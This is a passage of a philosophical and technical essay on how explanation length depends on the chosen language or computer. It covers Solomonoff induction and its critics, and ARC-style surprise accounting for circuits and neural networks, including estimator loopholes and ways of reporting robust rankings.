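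Solomonoff's method faces two familiar objections. The first is that it depends on the choice of computer. The standard reply is that the predictions based on any two universal computers almost certainly converge as data accumulate. The second objection is that no program can calculate the predictions, and the standard reply is that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that defenders cannot give both replies, because the approximations do not always converge.

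Different approximations fail on different sequences. A predictor that treats every digit as a fair coin toss fails on an endless string of zeros, which is the sequence Putnam's construction produces for it. A second predictor starts by giving equal probability to a fair coin and to a source that prints only zeros. After 20 zeros, it gives the next zero a probability of more than 99.9999 percent, while the first predictor still gives it 50 percent. Encoding 1,000 zeros takes 1,000 bits with the first predictor and about one bit with the second, and the gap keeps growing as the string gets longer.

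These two predictors are a simple illustration, but Neth shows that approximations to Solomonoff's method can differ in the same way, with one ruling out a computable sequence that another allows. A theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart then implies that a person using one approximation must assign some probability to shared evidence driving the two approximations toward complete disagreement.

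If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same sequences, they would converge, but each would exclude some computable patterns before any data arrived. Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid assumptions of that kind.

A referee suggested that a person could instead avoid the dilemma by adopting the uncomputable probabilities as their real beliefs and using the approximations only to report them. Neth replies that it is unclear how a person or a machine could have such beliefs, since a physical system can apparently only represent and act on computable probabilities. He thinks the dilemma is a problem for people who want a prior that everyone has to accept, but not for those who already regard a prior as a personal judgment.

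Solomonoff once called his method a "gold standard" that practical systems could try to approach. Sterkenburg objects that this advice has almost no content, because for any computable prediction method, however bad, one can choose a universal computer and a limit on its running time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's.

Sterkenburg applies the point to recent research on neural networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv, can describe briefly. They used the algorithm as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and suggested a link to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting as evidence that these networks favor functions that Lempel–Ziv compresses well. He sees no gain in calling this preference an approximation to a universal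 kind of simplicity, and would rather ask which kinds of data suit it.

### Information hidden in the estimator

Even with an agreed reference class, surprise accounting can miss some of the information that an explanation uses. Scoring an explanation requires an estimator, a procedure that calculates a probability from the explanation. The score counts the surprise of the explanation but not the information in the estimator.

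Daniels-Koch, a researcher outside ARC, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose an estimator for Hilton's circuit has a switch. When the switch is off, the estimator treats each output as a coin toss, and when it is on, the estimator runs the circuit on all 256 inputs. The explanation "on" takes one bit and leaves nothing unexplained, so it scores better than the 23-bit explanation even though it doesn't identify any gates.

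His other example is less contrived. One of ARC's early methods estimates the average result of a calculation that has m intermediate quantities. It treats the quantities as independent by default, and an explanation is an m × m table of yes-or-no entries marking which pairs to treat as related. With 100 quantities, the table has 10,000 entries. But someone could design an estimator that takes a single yes-or-no flag for whether to track every relationship or none. Setting the flag to yes gives the same estimate as a table full of yeses, and takes one bit instead of up to 10,000.

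Hilton's own calculation does a little of this. After someone points out the pattern of NOTs, one still has to work out how it affects each layer of the circuit. That takes the circuit's wiring and some arithmetic, which both belong to the estimator and add no bits to the explanation.

Daniels-Koch distinguished three ways to measure the surprise of an explanation:

- Description length is the number of bits needed to store the explanation.
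- Information gain is how much more probable the explanation makes the details inside the network, compared with the default assumption of independence.
- Computing cost is the amount of calculation the estimator needs when it uses the explanation.

For Hilton's circuit, description length and information gain agree. Stating that a pair of gates is opposite takes one bit. By default, each of the four combinations of AND and OR has probability 1/4. Knowing that the gates are opposite raises the probability of the actual combination to 1/2, which is also a gain of one bit.

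Information gain and description length can disagree about neural networks. Path patching tests which routes through a network matter by sending other inputs, drawn at random from a dataset, along the routes that an explanation treats as unimportant. In Daniels-Koch's version, each route that has to carry the real input adds log2 of the size of the dataset to the information gain. An explanation with ten important routes therefore has an information gain of about 100 bits if the dataset has 1,000 inputs, and about 200 if it has a million. A list of the ten routes takes the same number of bits in both cases. Daniels-Koch said he was skeptical, and very confused, about whether information gain is a reasonable measure.

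Measuring the amount of computation reveals the information hidden in his examples. Running Hilton's circuit on every input takes 3,840 gate evaluations (15 gates for each of 256 inputs), while confirming the full pattern takes 23 checks. Tracking every relationship among 100 quantities takes the same amount of work whether the instruction is a table or a flag. This measure also allows rough comparisons between very different methods. For a network with 12 layers, a method that calculates statistics layer by layer needs about 12 layer calculations, while one that uses 10,000 samples needs 120,000.

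However, computation is not measured in bits, so adding it to the score requires a conversion rate. Leonid Levin, who helped develop the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed a measure that adds log2 of a program's running time to its length. If we count each evaluation or check as one step, the switch would take 1 + 11.9 = 12.9 bits and the full pattern 23 + 4.5 = 27.5, so the switch would still score better. If each step added one bit, the totals would be 3,841 and 46, and the full pattern would score better. Daniels-Koch avoids the problem by keeping the measures separate. He would use description length or information gain to choose an explanation for a given estimator, and the amount of computation to compare estimators.

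### Charging for the language

The one-bit explanation of Hilton's circuit seems like cheating because its special symbol already contains the answer. One remedy is to add the length of any special symbol's definition to the total. If defining "joined to its own negation" takes 60 bits in a plain language of gates, the explanation takes 61 bits, which is longer than the 23-bit one.

Under this rule, new vocabulary is worth adding only if it saves more bits than its definition takes. The symbol takes 60 bits to define and shortens the explanation of each circuit like Hilton's by 22 bits, so it produces a net saving after three such circuits. Someone who kept encountering them would have good reason to adopt it. The rule also removes the advantage of Müller's second computer, since a definition of that computer has to include all million coin tosses.

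Including the estimator's length in the score does not prevent every trick. "Run the circuit on all inputs and count" is a short program, so including its length barely penalizes the switch to it. The score would also have to include the amount of computation.

A deeper problem is that the definitions must also be written in some language. People who speak of grue and bleen would agree that an explanation's length should include the definitions of any special vocabulary, but they would count "green" as special vocabulary. Counting definitions stops people from inventing a language to suit one explanation, but it does not choose between two languages that are already in use.

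Duersch and Catanach (2021) face this problem in *Parsimonious Inference*, where they describe a machine learning method that encodes a model's assumptions as a string of symbols and penalizes the model for the string's length. That length depends on the interpreter that reads the symbols. They argue that their theory is consistent with only one way of assigning probabilities across an ensemble of universal interpreters. Averaging over the ensemble could replace the arbitrary choice of a single interpreter, but someone would still have to decide which interpreters to include.

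### Looking for a natural computer

Müller's second computer is clearly less natural than the first. If we could define naturalness mathematically, we could use the most natural computer as the standard. Müller tried to do this by considering how easily computers imitate each other. The second computer can imitate the first after reading one extra digit, but the first needs a million extra digits to imitate the second.

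This suggests a random walk over computers, starting at any universal one. At each step, the current computer reads a random digit and then behaves like some computer, possibly a different one, that is waiting for the rest of its program. If that computer is universal, the walk moves to it. Computers that are easy to imitate should come up often, so the share of time the walk spends at each one could measure how natural it is. Averaging Kolmogorov complexity over all computers, weighted by these shares, would give a value that no longer depends on the choice of computer.

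Müller proved that this does not work for the set of all computers, because the walk never settles into stable shares. He constructed an infinite series of universal computers in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises rapidly toward 1. A walk that enters the series has some chance of moving along it forever. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

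The walk settles down for some smaller sets of computers, but the method cannot identify one of them as the natural set. If every computer in a set that works is changed to rename its outputs, swapping some strings for others according to a fixed rule, the new set works just as well. Grue is a renaming of this kind, since it exchanges green and blue after a certain date.

Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will run into the same ambiguity, because nothing in the mathematics determines which string should stand for which object. His theorems cover only his own method, so this broader claim is unproven, but Sterkenburg also finds no principled way to pick a most natural computer. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective one, but in his later writings he accepted the choice as a necessary and subjective part of the method that lets users express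 what they already know.

### Using the object's history

When someone made an object, how they made it can help determine the reference class. Hilton chose at random between AND and OR, so the class with 16 gates includes circuits he could not have produced, which is a good reason to prefer 23 bits to 47.

But the history does not completely determine the reference class. Every circuit that Hilton's whole procedure can produce has the pattern, so if the class includes only those circuits, the full explanation takes zero bits. We get 23 bits only if we treat the random choices as background and the copying and negating of the top half as something to explain.

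Neural networks have a more natural dividing line, the start of training. Before training, a program sets the weights at random from a distribution that its authors can publish. The untrained networks can then be the reference class, and everything that training added counts as optimization. This would remove one uncertainty in ARC's account of its ten-parameter network, which leaves the distribution of the weights unstated. It is probably the least arbitrary choice for a trained network, because it relies on a documented event instead of someone's idea of a typical network.

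The score would still depend on the choice of starting point. Engineers usually choose the starting distribution to make training work well, so two laboratories could reach identical weights from different distributions and get different scores. For a fine-tuned model, the starting point could be either random weights or the model before fine-tuning. In the second case, everything the model had already learned is taken as given and takes no bits to explain.

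Hilton's test for when to stop looking is less sensitive to the choice of language than the total description length is. With only AND and OR gates, one circuit in 2^23 has his pattern, and the explanation takes 23 bits. With all 16 gates, one circuit in 2^47 has it, and the explanation takes 47 bits. If the optimization consists of imposing the pattern, the amount of optimization and the length of the explanation rise together, so the test can give the same answer in both languages even though the explanation is about twice as long in the second.

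None of this helps with emeralds or laws of physics, since nobody knows what distribution they came from.

### Reporting what would reverse a ranking

The remaining remedy is to try several languages and report only the rankings that hold in all of them. The full explanation of Hilton's circuit ranks first whether the language has 2 kinds of gate or 16, and "Birds fly, but penguins do not" ranks first whether the vocabulary has 64 words or a million. The order of the two middle explanations of the circuit changes with the language, so it doesn't support any conclusion.

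Someone still has to decide which languages to try, and a sufficiently strange one will reverse almost any ranking, so it is more informative to report how strange a language would have to be to do so. For Hilton's circuit, we can keep the rest of the scoring fixed and vary only the probability that a pair of gates is opposite. The full explanation needs 16 bits for the other facts, so it beats the final OR gate as long as the seven pairs take less than 91.25 bits. It loses only if we consider each opposite pair less likely than about 1 in 8,400, and readers can judge whether that is reasonable for a circuit.
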